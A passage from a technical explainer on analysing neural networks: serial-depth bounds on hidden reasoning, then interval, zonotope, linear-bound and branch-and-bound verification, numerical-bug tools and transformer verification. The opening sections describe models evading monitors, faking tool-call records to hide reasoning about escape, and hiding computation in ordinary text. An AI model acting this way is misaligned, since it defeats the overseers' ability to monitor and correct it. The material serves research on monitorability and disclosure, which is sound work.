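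Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle what a particular model can do, because the conjecture concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas Gemma 3 27B has a maximum length of about 128,000 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of that length is about 17, so a depth bound of 11,662 is not low. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), when AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the argument to experts in circuit complexity, they told him that a depth bound is of significant use only if it is very low.

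The same essay gives two rough estimates of the effect of depth. About 1.3 times as many layers may double the length of the tasks a model can complete without chain of thought, though the essay gives the exact figure with little confidence. Doubling a model's ability to evade monitors on a sabotage benchmark may take six to eight times as many layers. If either estimate is roughly right, hidden reasoning increases gradually with depth, and no particular bound marks the point where it becomes dangerous.

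Some dangerous tasks may also need little hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues expect that an AI would have to develop and revise a strategy at length to set up a secret copy of itself or gain power. But the models in the Hugging Face attack faked records of their tool calls, the requests an agent makes to run programs. A model that can do this only has to think of the trick silently, and can then hide further reasoning about an escape inside the faked calls.

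### Readable text can still mislead

Low depth forces long reasoning through text, but that text may not mean what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a Transformer can in theory hide computation in ordinary-looking sentences, and they expect that enough fine-tuning could teach a model to do so. They also cite more encouraging experiments on current models, in which models that needed chain of thought to solve a task struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

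Training can also make the text harder to understand without changing the depth. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, Sheffield and colleagues still count its tokens as readable. They chose this so that a developer could work out the depth in advance, and they recommend measuring legibility separately. One test replaces the model's reasoning with a paraphrase and checks whether the model's performance drops. A drop suggests that the model relied on something other than the plain meaning, although unfamiliar wording can also cause a drop.

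High depth does not always indicate hidden reasoning. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high bound because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation procedures, which add about 12,200 steps in total. Each procedure works on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure. Weighting each path by the amount of computation on it might fix the problem.

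### The dispute over Astra

Depth became a public issue in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a looped Transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

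Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, argued that looping does not in itself suppress written reasoning, because it adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers or a larger model would. The depth calculation supports this, since 32 layers run twice have about the same depth as 64 layers run once.

However, an operator may be able to change the number of loops. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-authored the Redwood Research measure, objected that Pachocki's statement would be true even if OpenAI could easily increase Astra's depth later. Huginn, a looped model from academic research, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could then run with 64. A certificate of depth for such a model must therefore state the largest number of loops it covers.

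OpenAI's own tests found Astra's chain of thought substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but think greater depth could be a significant factor. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has not published the models' architectures. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report the depth of all their most capable general-purpose models, including those they use only internally. Outside evaluators could verify the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the designs. The proposal also asks companies to disclose whether their agents exchange unreadable data, because agents that share parts of their KV caches could communicate without text while adding very little depth.

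## Bounding the values a network can compute

An engineer may want to prove that an image classifier still outputs the right digit after any slight change to the image, or that a robot's controller never outputs a speed command above a certain limit. Proving these behavioural properties requires bounds on the values the network computes, which labels (whose data may have influenced a value) and depth (how many operations led to it) don't provide. The analysis therefore needs abstract values that describe ranges of numbers, and transfer rules that use the learned weights.

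The following network is small enough to work through by hand:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y is always below 2.5. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, y equals 2x₁. If only one is positive, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. If neither is positive, y is 0. The maximum is therefore 2, which proves the claim. Checking every case is easy for two ReLUs but impractical for thousands, so analysts start with methods that need less computation.

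### Intervals

An interval [l, u] stands for all the numbers from l to u. Its transfer rules are simple:

| Operator | Output interval |
|---|---|
| Addition | [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂] |
| Multiplication by a weight w | [wl, wu], with the ends swapped if w is negative |
| Product of two variable values | From the smallest to the largest of l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂ and u₁u₂ |
| ReLU | [max(0, l), max(0, u)] |

In the example, the intervals are [−2, 2] for z₁ and z₂, [0, 2] for each ReLU output, and [0, 4] for y. The bound on y is too loose to prove the claim because the intervals do not record that z₁ and z₂ share an input. For y to reach 4, z₁ and z₂ would both have to be 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once.

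Scientists used interval arithmetic to track measurement errors long before computers existed. According to Albarghouthi, researchers first applied it to verifying neural networks in 2018. Interval arithmetic takes little computation because an implementation can compute all of a layer's lower bounds with one set of matrix operations and all its upper bounds with another.

Intervals suit some forms of local robustness because they describe the permitted inputs exactly. If every pixel may change by up to 0.2, for example, the permitted images form a box. The analyst passes this box through the network and compares the resulting score ranges. If one class scores between 0.1 and 0.2 and the other between 0.3 and 0.4, the second class scores higher for every permitted image. If the second range were 0.15 to 0.4, the ranges would overlap and the analysis could neither prove nor disprove robustness.

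Other limits fit a box less well. If the limit applies to the straight-line distance between two images, the permitted images form a ball, which the analyst has to enclose in a box. For images of 784 pixels, the corners of that box are 28 times as far from the original image as the limit allows.

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep track of what values have in common. The analysis writes each value as a sum

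c₀ + c₁ε₁ + … + cₘεₘ,

where the c's are known numbers and each ε may be anything from −1 to 1. Different values can contain the same ε, so terms can cancel. With ε₁ for x₁ and ε₂ for x₂, z₁ is ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ is ε₁ − ε₂. Their sum is exactly 2ε₁, whereas intervals would give a range from −4 to 4.

ReLU is harder because it is not linear. If its input z is never negative, the output is z, and if z is never positive, the output is 0. If z runs from l below zero to u above it, Albarghouthi encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram whose sides have slope λ = u/(u − l):

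ReLU(z) → λz + η + ηε′, where η = u(1 − λ)/2.

The new symbol ε′ covers the height of the parallelogram. In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so λ and η are both ½. This gives

ReLU(z₁) → 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃

ReLU(z₂) → 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄

y → 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

The result lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3, but the lower bound has worsened from 0 to −1, because part of the parallelogram lies below zero. An analyst can run both methods and keep the better bound on each side.

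Zonotopes also remove one of the false alarms from sign analysis. Sign analysis could not show that x + ReLU(−x) + 1 is positive, but for x between −1 and 1, the zonotope for this expression is 1.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, which is at least 0.5.

The same cancellation helps when comparing scores. Suppose one class scores 2 + ε₁ and another 4 + ε₁ + ε₂. Their intervals, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap. But the difference between the scores is 2 + ε₂, which is at least 1, so the second class always scores higher. However, every ReLU whose input may have either sign adds another ε, and tools for large networks have to drop some symbols to stay fast.

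### Linear bounds

A tighter description of ReLU uses three straight lines. When l is below zero and u above it, ReLU(z) never rises above the line through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), so

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If the input z to a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most the height of the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). These three bounds enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over that range. An analysis that keeps all three inequalities for every ReLU has to solve a linear program each time it needs a bound.

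DeepPoly, from 2019, and CROWN, from 2018, avoid this by keeping only one line above each ReLU and one line below. The analysis starts from the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In the example, the upper line is (z + 2)/2, so

y ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so any of these lines can serve as the lower bound. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. In this example the slope is ½, which yields y ≥ x₁ ≥ −1, the same lower bound as the zonotope. Setting α = 0 yields y ≥ 0, which is exact. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the lines separately for each neuron and treats Fast-Lin as a special case. CROWN also covers smooth functions such as tanh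 and sigmoid.

Every permitted α gives a sound bound, so a program can search for the best one without risking a false certificate. *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary programs. Its tool constructs a family of sound results for an instruction and searches it with gradients for as long as the user allows. The tool reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

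In the example, the upper bound can't go below 3 whichever lines are chosen, because each ReLU is approximated separately. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, but the triangles allow each ReLU to output as much as 1.5 instead of 1. Solving the full linear program doesn't lower the bound either, because it uses the same triangles.

Gomber and colleagues give an example of the same problem in an ordinary loop. x starts at 30 and y at 10, and each round adds y to x and then doubles y. The difference x − y therefore stays at 20. An analysis that tracks bounds on sums and differences of pairs of variables can prove this if it treats the two instructions as a single step, but not if it handles them one at a time.

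### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. For a ReLU network, the natural split is on the sign of a ReLU's input, because the ReLU is linear in each case and needs no approximation.

| Case | Upper bound on y | Its largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 | 3 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 |
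| z₁ ≥ 0 | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |

Splitting on z₁ settles the case where z₁ is negative but leaves the upper bound on y at 3 in the other case. Splitting that case on z₂ lowers the bound to 2 in both halves. This proves that y is below 2.5, which none of the three methods above could do without splitting. If the claim had been that y is below 1.9, the solver would have found a counterexample, such as x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y is 2.

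In this example, each bound is small enough even if x₁ and x₂ range over the whole square. In general, the solver also has to use the inequalities that define each case, so it solves a linear program for each case. Once it has split every ReLU, the answer is exact.

Good bounds keep the number of cases far below the maximum, which was 2^120 for the digit network. The solver didn't need to split z₂ in the case where z₁ was negative, because the bound there was already 2. It also doesn't need to split any ReLU whose input interval lies entirely on one side of zero.

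Another option is to split the inputs. Dividing the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 gives three pieces with upper bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which also proves the claim. Finer pieces bring the bound closer to 2 without reaching it. Splitting works well for a controller with a few sensors but poorly for images, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels once produces 2^784 boxes.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

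Certified training changes the network so that quickly computed bounds are good enough. At each training step, the program computes bounds on the class scores that hold for all permitted changes to an image. It then takes the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class, which together give the worst result the bounds allow. Training adjusts the weights to improve this worst case, usually along with the result on the unchanged image.

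A small change to the example shows why this works. Let w be the weight on x₂:

y = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − wx₂).

For any w between 0 and 1, the true maximum of y is 2. The interval bound is 2(1 + w), which is 4 when w is 1 and falls to 2 as w approaches 0. Training that penalises the interval bound therefore pushes w down, and once w is below 0.25, intervals can prove that y is below 2.5 without splitting.

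Certified training makes the network less flexible. When x₁ is 0, y equals w times the size of x₂, so a network with a small w barely responds to x₂. If the task depends on x₂, accuracy will suffer. Certified training also doesn't help with a network that somebody else has trained, unless the analyst is willing to change its weights.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests classifiers designed for a different bound. For each pair of classes, a Lipschitz constant L limits how much the gap between their scores can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the correct class leads every other class by more than Lε for that pair, no image within distance ε of the original can change the answer. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 98.4% accuracy passes this check for about 95% of test images at a distance of 0.3, if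 rounding errors are ignored. The check takes milliseconds per image.

### Overflow, division by zero and logarithms

An analyser can use the same intervals to find arithmetic failures. A logarithm needs a positive input, a division needs a nonzero divisor, and in 32-bit arithmetic an exponential overflows to infinity once its input exceeds about 88.7. The analyser computes an interval for the input of each such operator and warns if the interval includes a forbidden value.

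*Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren et al., 2020) was the first paper to bound the values a network can compute by analysing its architecture before training. Its tool, DEBAR, starts from ranges for the weights as well as the inputs. Its conclusions hold for every setting of the weights within those ranges, which places them between structural and behavioural properties. Many of the ranges come from the code that sets the initial weights, and training may move a weight outside them. To certify the finished model, a developer needs to check that the trained weights are still in range.

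One example computes the reciprocals of the areas of 100 rectangles. Each rectangle has a centre with coordinates between −1 and 1 and extends by an offset between 0 and 2 in each direction. The code subtracts the offset from the centre to get one corner and adds it to get the opposite one. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the corners' coordinates by [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], the width and height by [−2, 6], and the area by [−12, 36]. The area's interval includes zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is correct, because an offset of zero gives an area of zero.

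If the offsets are instead between 1 and 2, the code is safe, but intervals still allow a width of zero and produce a false alarm. DEBAR avoids this by also recording linear equations between tensors. These show that the width, (centre + offset) − (centre − offset), is twice the offset, so the area is between 4 and 16.

DEBAR saves time by using one interval for a whole block of a tensor and dividing the block only when the code treats its parts differently. With a separate interval for every element, the analysis did not finish within 30 minutes on 33 of the 57 architectures tested, while DEBAR took less than three minutes on each.

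Zhang and colleagues' analysis issued 529 warnings on 48 architectures from TensorFlow's research collection. They judged 299 of them correct, although 202 of those came from a single architecture and one mistake can trigger warnings at several operators. They confirmed 204 by making the operator fail and the rest from developers' fixes or by their own reasoning. The other 230 were false alarms. About half of these came from operators that select elements by an index unknown before the run, and 50 came from loops. Without the linear equations, the analysis would have raised 641 false alarms.

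*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced RANUM, which, unlike DEBAR, can handle the dynamic graphs that many PyTorch programs produce. RANUM found all 79 known defects in a set of 63 real programs, compared with 48 for DEBAR, and took about three seconds or less for each.

RANUM also searches for concrete failures that confirm its warnings. In one program, a softmax produces two probabilities and the code takes the logarithm of each. In exact arithmetic a softmax output is never zero, but RANUM found weights and an input for which 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. It then constructed a training example that leads to such weights in one training step. Across all 79 defects, the search for a training example succeeded in 93% of attempts.

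Finally, RANUM suggests a repair, usually a limit on the operator's input, and uses the intervals to prove that the failure can no longer occur. In 37 of 40 cases, its repair was at least as good as the developers' own. In two of the other three, developers had added 0.000001 to the input of a logarithm, which protects it just as well and interferes less with training. Another 13 defects needed no repair, for example because the divisor was extremely unlikely to come close enough to zero to cause a failure.

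A network can also compute a wrong result while every number stays within its permitted range. Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, describe a PyTorch function that measures the similarity of two vectors. It replaces any length below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸, so for one very short vector it returned 0.84 instead of 0.91. An interval analysis that looks for infinities would miss this error. The team trained small models to steer test inputs towards such errors and found 13 new bugs in real programs, along with all 79 known ones. In one case, an error made a brain-scan classifier miss a tumour.

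Neither testing a model nor monitoring it while it runs can prove that no errors remain. *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (2026) describes a monitor that performs each arithmetic operation three times, which makes the program at least three times slower. For a large dataset, the paper recommends running the monitor on a representative sample.

### Proving that nothing overflows

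Murray proves that a network cannot overflow on any input within a given distance of a chosen one. The method bounds the length of the vector entering each layer in turn, allowing for the rounding errors so far. Multiplying this bound by the length of the layer's longest row of weights limits the sum of the magnitudes of the products that any neuron adds up. The layer cannot overflow if this sum, plus the bias and a margin for rounding, is below the largest number the format can store, and every individual product is too. The theory, which Murray checked with the proof assistant Rocq, covers networks of dense layers with ReLU or similar activation functions.

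*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines an interval analysis that accounts for numerical failures by adding an abstract value that covers every possible number and "not a number". The analysis's output ranges contain everything the floating-point network can produce.

Such bounds would also complete the argument about causal masks. A mask of minus infinity blocks later tokens only if their value vectors stay finite, and a mask of −10,000 works only if the attention scores are not too large. Many language models normalise each token's vector before computing attention, which limits the vector's length. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the limit is 64 before any learned scaling. If the query and key matrices cannot lengthen a vector, no score can exceed 64 × 64 = 4,096. Dividing by the usual scale factor, about 11.3 for queries and keys of 128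 numbers, reduces this to about 362. Masked scores would then be more than 9,000 below the largest unmasked score, and a difference of 104 is enough for their weights to round to zero.

If each matrix could make a vector four times as long, the bound would be about 5,800 and the proof would fail, even if real scores never came near that value.

### A scanner that counts warnings

Some tools use static analysis terms but do not produce proofs. CGVulnScan, which Harishankar (2026) presents in *Static Vulnerability Analysis of Neural Network Computational Graphs*, scans a graph in about 2.6 seconds for signs of weak robustness, numerical errors and leakage of training data. It computes intervals and tracks labels, but it also assigns risk scores by rules of thumb. For example, it multiplies a layer's robustness risk by 1.25 if the layer contains batch normalisation, a common rescaling step,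 and adds 2.5 to the privacy risk for a connection that skips over layers near the end of the network. Harishankar set these numbers by hand and has not tested how much the results depend on them.

The paper reports results for three image classifiers. The attack success rate comes from a separate test in which a program searched for small changes to images that would make each model misclassify them.

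| | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness warnings | 3 | 20 | 69 |
| Numerical warnings | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy warnings | 13 | 26 | 109 |
| Total | 17 | 47 | 180 |
| Attack success rate | 24.1% | 71.3% | 87.6% |

The three models rank in the same order by warnings as by attacks, but a random ordering would match one time in six. Harishankar cautions against reading the raw counts as a robustness ranking, because the scanner has more places to find something in a graph with more operators, and EfficientNetV2-S has by far the most operators. Nobody has compared the privacy warnings with real attacks.

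The scanner also multiplies the bounds for each layer to get a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For EfficientNetV2-S, the result is about 10^108, which is too large to certify anything. Murray's check uses the same kind of quantity successfully, but on small networks trained to keep it low. The constants for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 are almost equal, although one model has nearly seven times as many robustness warnings as the other.

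If a sound analyser gives no warning that a logarithm could receive zero, it has proved that this cannot happen within the stated ranges. A lack of warnings from CGVulnScan is not a proof, because the tool looks for known patterns, such as a softmax that takes exponentials without first subtracting the largest score. It can recognise this pattern only if the graph contains the separate steps. If softmax appears as a single operator, the graph doesn't show how the software carries it out, and the scanner reports nothing. Harishankar therefore warns that the low counts of numerical warnings are not evidence that the three models are numerically sound, and recommends the tool only for screening models before deployment.

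## How large a network the value bounds can handle

The main example in the previous section has two ReLUs, but an ordinary image classifier has millions of neurons. At that size, computing the bounds may take more time or memory than an analyst has. Each layer's approximation also adds to the error from earlier layers, so the final bounds may be too loose to prove anything useful.

### Large image classifiers

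DeepPoly describes each neuron by linear formulas in terms of other neurons. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, a table with one coefficient for every pair of neurons would have about 185 trillion entries. Almost all of them would be zero, because a neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small window of the layer before it.

Practical tools store only the blocks that can be non-zero, but they must track where those blocks are. Suppose a network applies a convolution of width three, a ReLU and another convolution of width three. The bound on an output first involves three ReLU outputs, then three ReLU inputs, and finally five of the network's inputs. This pattern doesn't depend on the weights, so Scepter, the tool by Singh and colleagues that separates architecture from numbers, works out all such patterns in advance and generates a program for the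 remaining numerical work. General tools work out the patterns during the analysis, so the GPU often waits while the CPU works out what to multiply next.

Scepter ran DeepPoly on VGG-16 and on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons. None of the other tools in the comparison could complete DeepPoly on either network. The largest network any of them could complete it on was ResNet34, with about 968,000 neurons. On networks both could handle, Scepter was on average 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for computing linear bounds.

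In these results, an analysis counts as complete when it returns bounds, however loose. If the bounds on every class score are −1,000 and 1,000, the analysis is complete but proves nothing about the classification. A faster analysis can still lead to more proofs, because branch and bound repeats it on many small cases. Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure with Scepter and with auto_LiRPA, allowing 25 seconds per property. The Scepter version proved 68 properties for which the auto_LiRPA version ran out of time.

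Memory is still a constraint on a single GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) takes two methods that developers use to spread large models over several GPUs and applies them to verification.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives each tool an ONNX model, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 tools on computers of equal cost in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

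α,β-CROWN, which is built on auto_LiRPA and combines linear bounds with branch and bound, came first. It had also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second. A team at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it combines most of the known methods, including zonotopes, adjustable linear bounds and branch and bound on a GPU. Each wrong answer lost 150 points, so a tool that often made mistakes could hardly have placed so high, but a good score does not prove that the code is sound. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, came ninth.

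The tasks vary widely in size:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classify small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classify photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | Generate pictures of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

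The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest cGAN model has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a tool can divide the input ranges into small pieces. The VGGNet16 benchmark uses the largest network, but some of its 18 tasks allow only one pixel to change.

The ViT benchmark contains two vision Transformers, which cut a picture into patches and treat the patches as tokens. The models are tiny compared with any current language model, with two and three layers and three attention heads per layer. The designers also replaced the usual layer normalisation with a kind that is easier to analyse. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the models classify only 60% and 62% of unchanged pictures correctly. In the benchmark tasks, each colour value may change by 1/255, or one brightness level. The designers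 left out pictures that a simple bound could already settle and pictures with a known counterexample, then allowed 100 seconds for each remaining task.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. In the competition's figures for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, standard accuracy is 83.54% and certified accuracy is 66.04%. About a fifth of the correctly classified images therefore have no proof. Some of these may have counterexamples that nobody has found, while others may be robust but too hard to verify in the time allowed.

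### Products of two uncertain values

Most layers multiply uncertain values by known weights, which is easy to bound. Attention multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. The graph of the product qk is a saddle, so no plane fits closely above all of it.

Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Two planes touch the saddle from above:

qk ≤ q − k + 1

qk ≤ −q + k + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives −1, but the first gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first plane gives −1 and the second gives 3. At q = k = 0, both give 1, although the product is zero.

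These errors add up. A head in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, computes each attention score by summing 64 products and dividing the total by 8. If every product had the ranges above, either plane would overestimate a score of zero by 64/8 = 8. Softmax then takes the exponential of the score, which turns an error of 8 into a factor of almost 3,000.

An analysis could keep both planes and always use the lower one, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially from layer to layer. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, avoid this with a ReLU. If A and B are the heights of the two planes, the lower one is

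min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B).

The analysis can now use the existing adjustable lower lines for ReLU. Replacing ReLU(A − B) with α(A − B) gives a single plane, (1 − α)A + αB, which is a sound upper bound for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, α = ½ gives the flat bound qk ≤ 1. Its largest error is 2, compared with 4 for either original plane.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 1,400 tasks with ten models, including TinyBERT, a small language model. For most tasks it gave tighter results than the earlier method, which always uses the same plane, but it took longer. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, also introduces adjustable linear bounds for these products.

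### Softmax

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, but a verifier that treats the weights as independent ignores the constraint on their sum. Suppose three tokens have scores between 0 and 1 and values of 0, 5 and 10, and we want a lower bound on the weighted average of the values. Each weight lies between 0.155 and 0.576.

| What the analysis uses | Lower bound |
|---|---|
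| The range of each weight separately | 2.33 |
| The ranges, and the fact that the weights sum to 1 | 2.90 |
| The exact softmax formula over the score ranges | 3.18 |

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the exact minimum quickly. If all the scores but one stay fixed, the weighted average moves in only one direction as that score increases, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. For K tokens, this leaves 2^K combinations. But if the tokens are sorted from lowest to highest value, the minimum always occurs with the first few tokens at their highest possible scores and the rest at their lowest, so the program has to try only K + 1 combinations. In the example, the minimum occurs when the first token's score is 1 and the other two are 0, which gives an average of 15/(e + 2) ≈ 3.18.

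The tests used small attention models that classify handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, CROWN proved robustness for 20.3% of the correctly classified images in a task with only two digits. The new method raised this to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it raised the rate only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

This bound is already exact given only the score ranges, so a tighter one requires information about how the scores depend on each other and on the values. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, keeps some of that information by treating queries, keys and values together in one optimisation problem. For small perturbations, the bound's error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size. On GPT-2, the bound was tighter than CROWN's for every attention head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The experiment tested one head at a time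 and perturbed that head's inputs directly, so the result does not give a bound for the whole model.

### How close the methods come to GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closest to analysing a complete model of this kind. They test whether the most likely next token from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 stays the same when every number in the prompt's embeddings may change by up to 0.002. Their method replaces the network near the original prompt with a linear approximation plus an error term. This avoids the looseness that builds up when an analysis goes through the layers one at a time.

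In 45 of 50 cases, the bounds showed that no other token in the top 20 could overtake the most likely one. Extending the comparison to the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens reduced this to 20 cases.

These results are not strict certificates, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the error term by sampling nearby inputs. They doubled the estimate as a safety margin, but an input they didn't sample could still have a larger error. They searched for counterexamples on GPT-2 and a much smaller model and found none. Their formula for rigorously bounding the error gave values at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimates on a small test Transformer.

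Bounds also get looser from layer to layer. In a separate test, the team tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same when the embeddings change by up to 0.001. The method succeeded in 70.2% of cases in the first layer, where a search for counterexamples showed that the true rate was at most 72.7%. In the second layer, it succeeded in 47.9% of cases, and the true rate was at most 78.1%. For the second layer of a version with 355 million parameters, each input of only eight tokens took about 45 minutes.

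Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They analyse GPT-2 one layer at a time, on sets built from sampled values. To cover the whole model this way, an analyst would have to choose a box of permitted inputs for each layer and prove that every output of a layer falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6, the sets they used were about five times too small for this. Gemma 3 27B, one of the open models whose serial depth Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated, has more than 200 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2.

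### Theoretical limits

Better engineering cannot remove every obstacle, because verifying a ReLU network is at least as hard as 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding, for a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

To turn this into a verification problem, give the network one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause above becomes

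clause = 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

This is 0 if x₂ is true and the other two are false, and 1 for every other choice. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network subtracts a penalty for each one:

penalty(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1).

The penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let y be the sum of all the clause values minus all the penalties. If there are m clauses, y is at most m, and it equals m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A proof that y is always below m therefore proves that the clauses have no solution.

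Deciding whether a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, because a counterexample is easy to check. A verifier that could settle every such question in polynomial time could also solve 3-SAT, and therefore every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. The lecture slides *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* credit this result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. Ataei proves that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard with only two tokens, if the query varies too. An efficient exact method exists when the query is fixed, so the difficulty comes from the product of query and key and not from softmax.

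NP-completeness does not determine how quickly the running time must grow. To bound that growth from below, theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Under this assumption, the encoding above implies that the hardest ReLU networks take time exponential in their number of ReLUs to analyze. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, but NP-completeness still holds because it does not depend on the hypothesis.

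The refutation doesn't immediately make verifiers faster. To use a 3-SAT algorithm on a network, an analyst would have to translate the network's arithmetic into clauses, which takes many variables for every multiplication. The resulting formula would have far more variables than the network has ReLUs, so an algorithm that runs in subexponential time in the number of variables may still be slower than splitting on the ReLUs.

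Some of the looseness of incomplete methods is also unavoidable. In the previous section's example, approximating each ReLU separately left the upper bound at 3, although the true maximum is 2. In 2019 Salman and colleagues named the limit on all such methods the convex relaxation barrier. To get past it, a verifier must split cases or use facts about several neurons together, such as that the two ReLU outputs in the example never add up to more than 2. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, does both. Ataei finds similar looseness in attention, where methods that bound one operation at a time add up the separate worst cases, even when these cannot all occur for the same input.

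Certified training can't make interval analysis work for every property. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true property of those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

### Boxes and sentences

A small box is a reasonable specification for images, because a person will hardly notice a change of at most 1/255 in each pixel. Text has no such small changes, because a writer either replaces a word or leaves it alone. Verifiers of language models often put the box around the embeddings instead, although almost none of the vectors in it belong to a word.

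Such a certificate can cover as little as one sentence. The box in the GPT-2 experiment has a radius of 0.002, which is about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token by Zhang and colleagues' calibration, so it contains no sentence other than the original.

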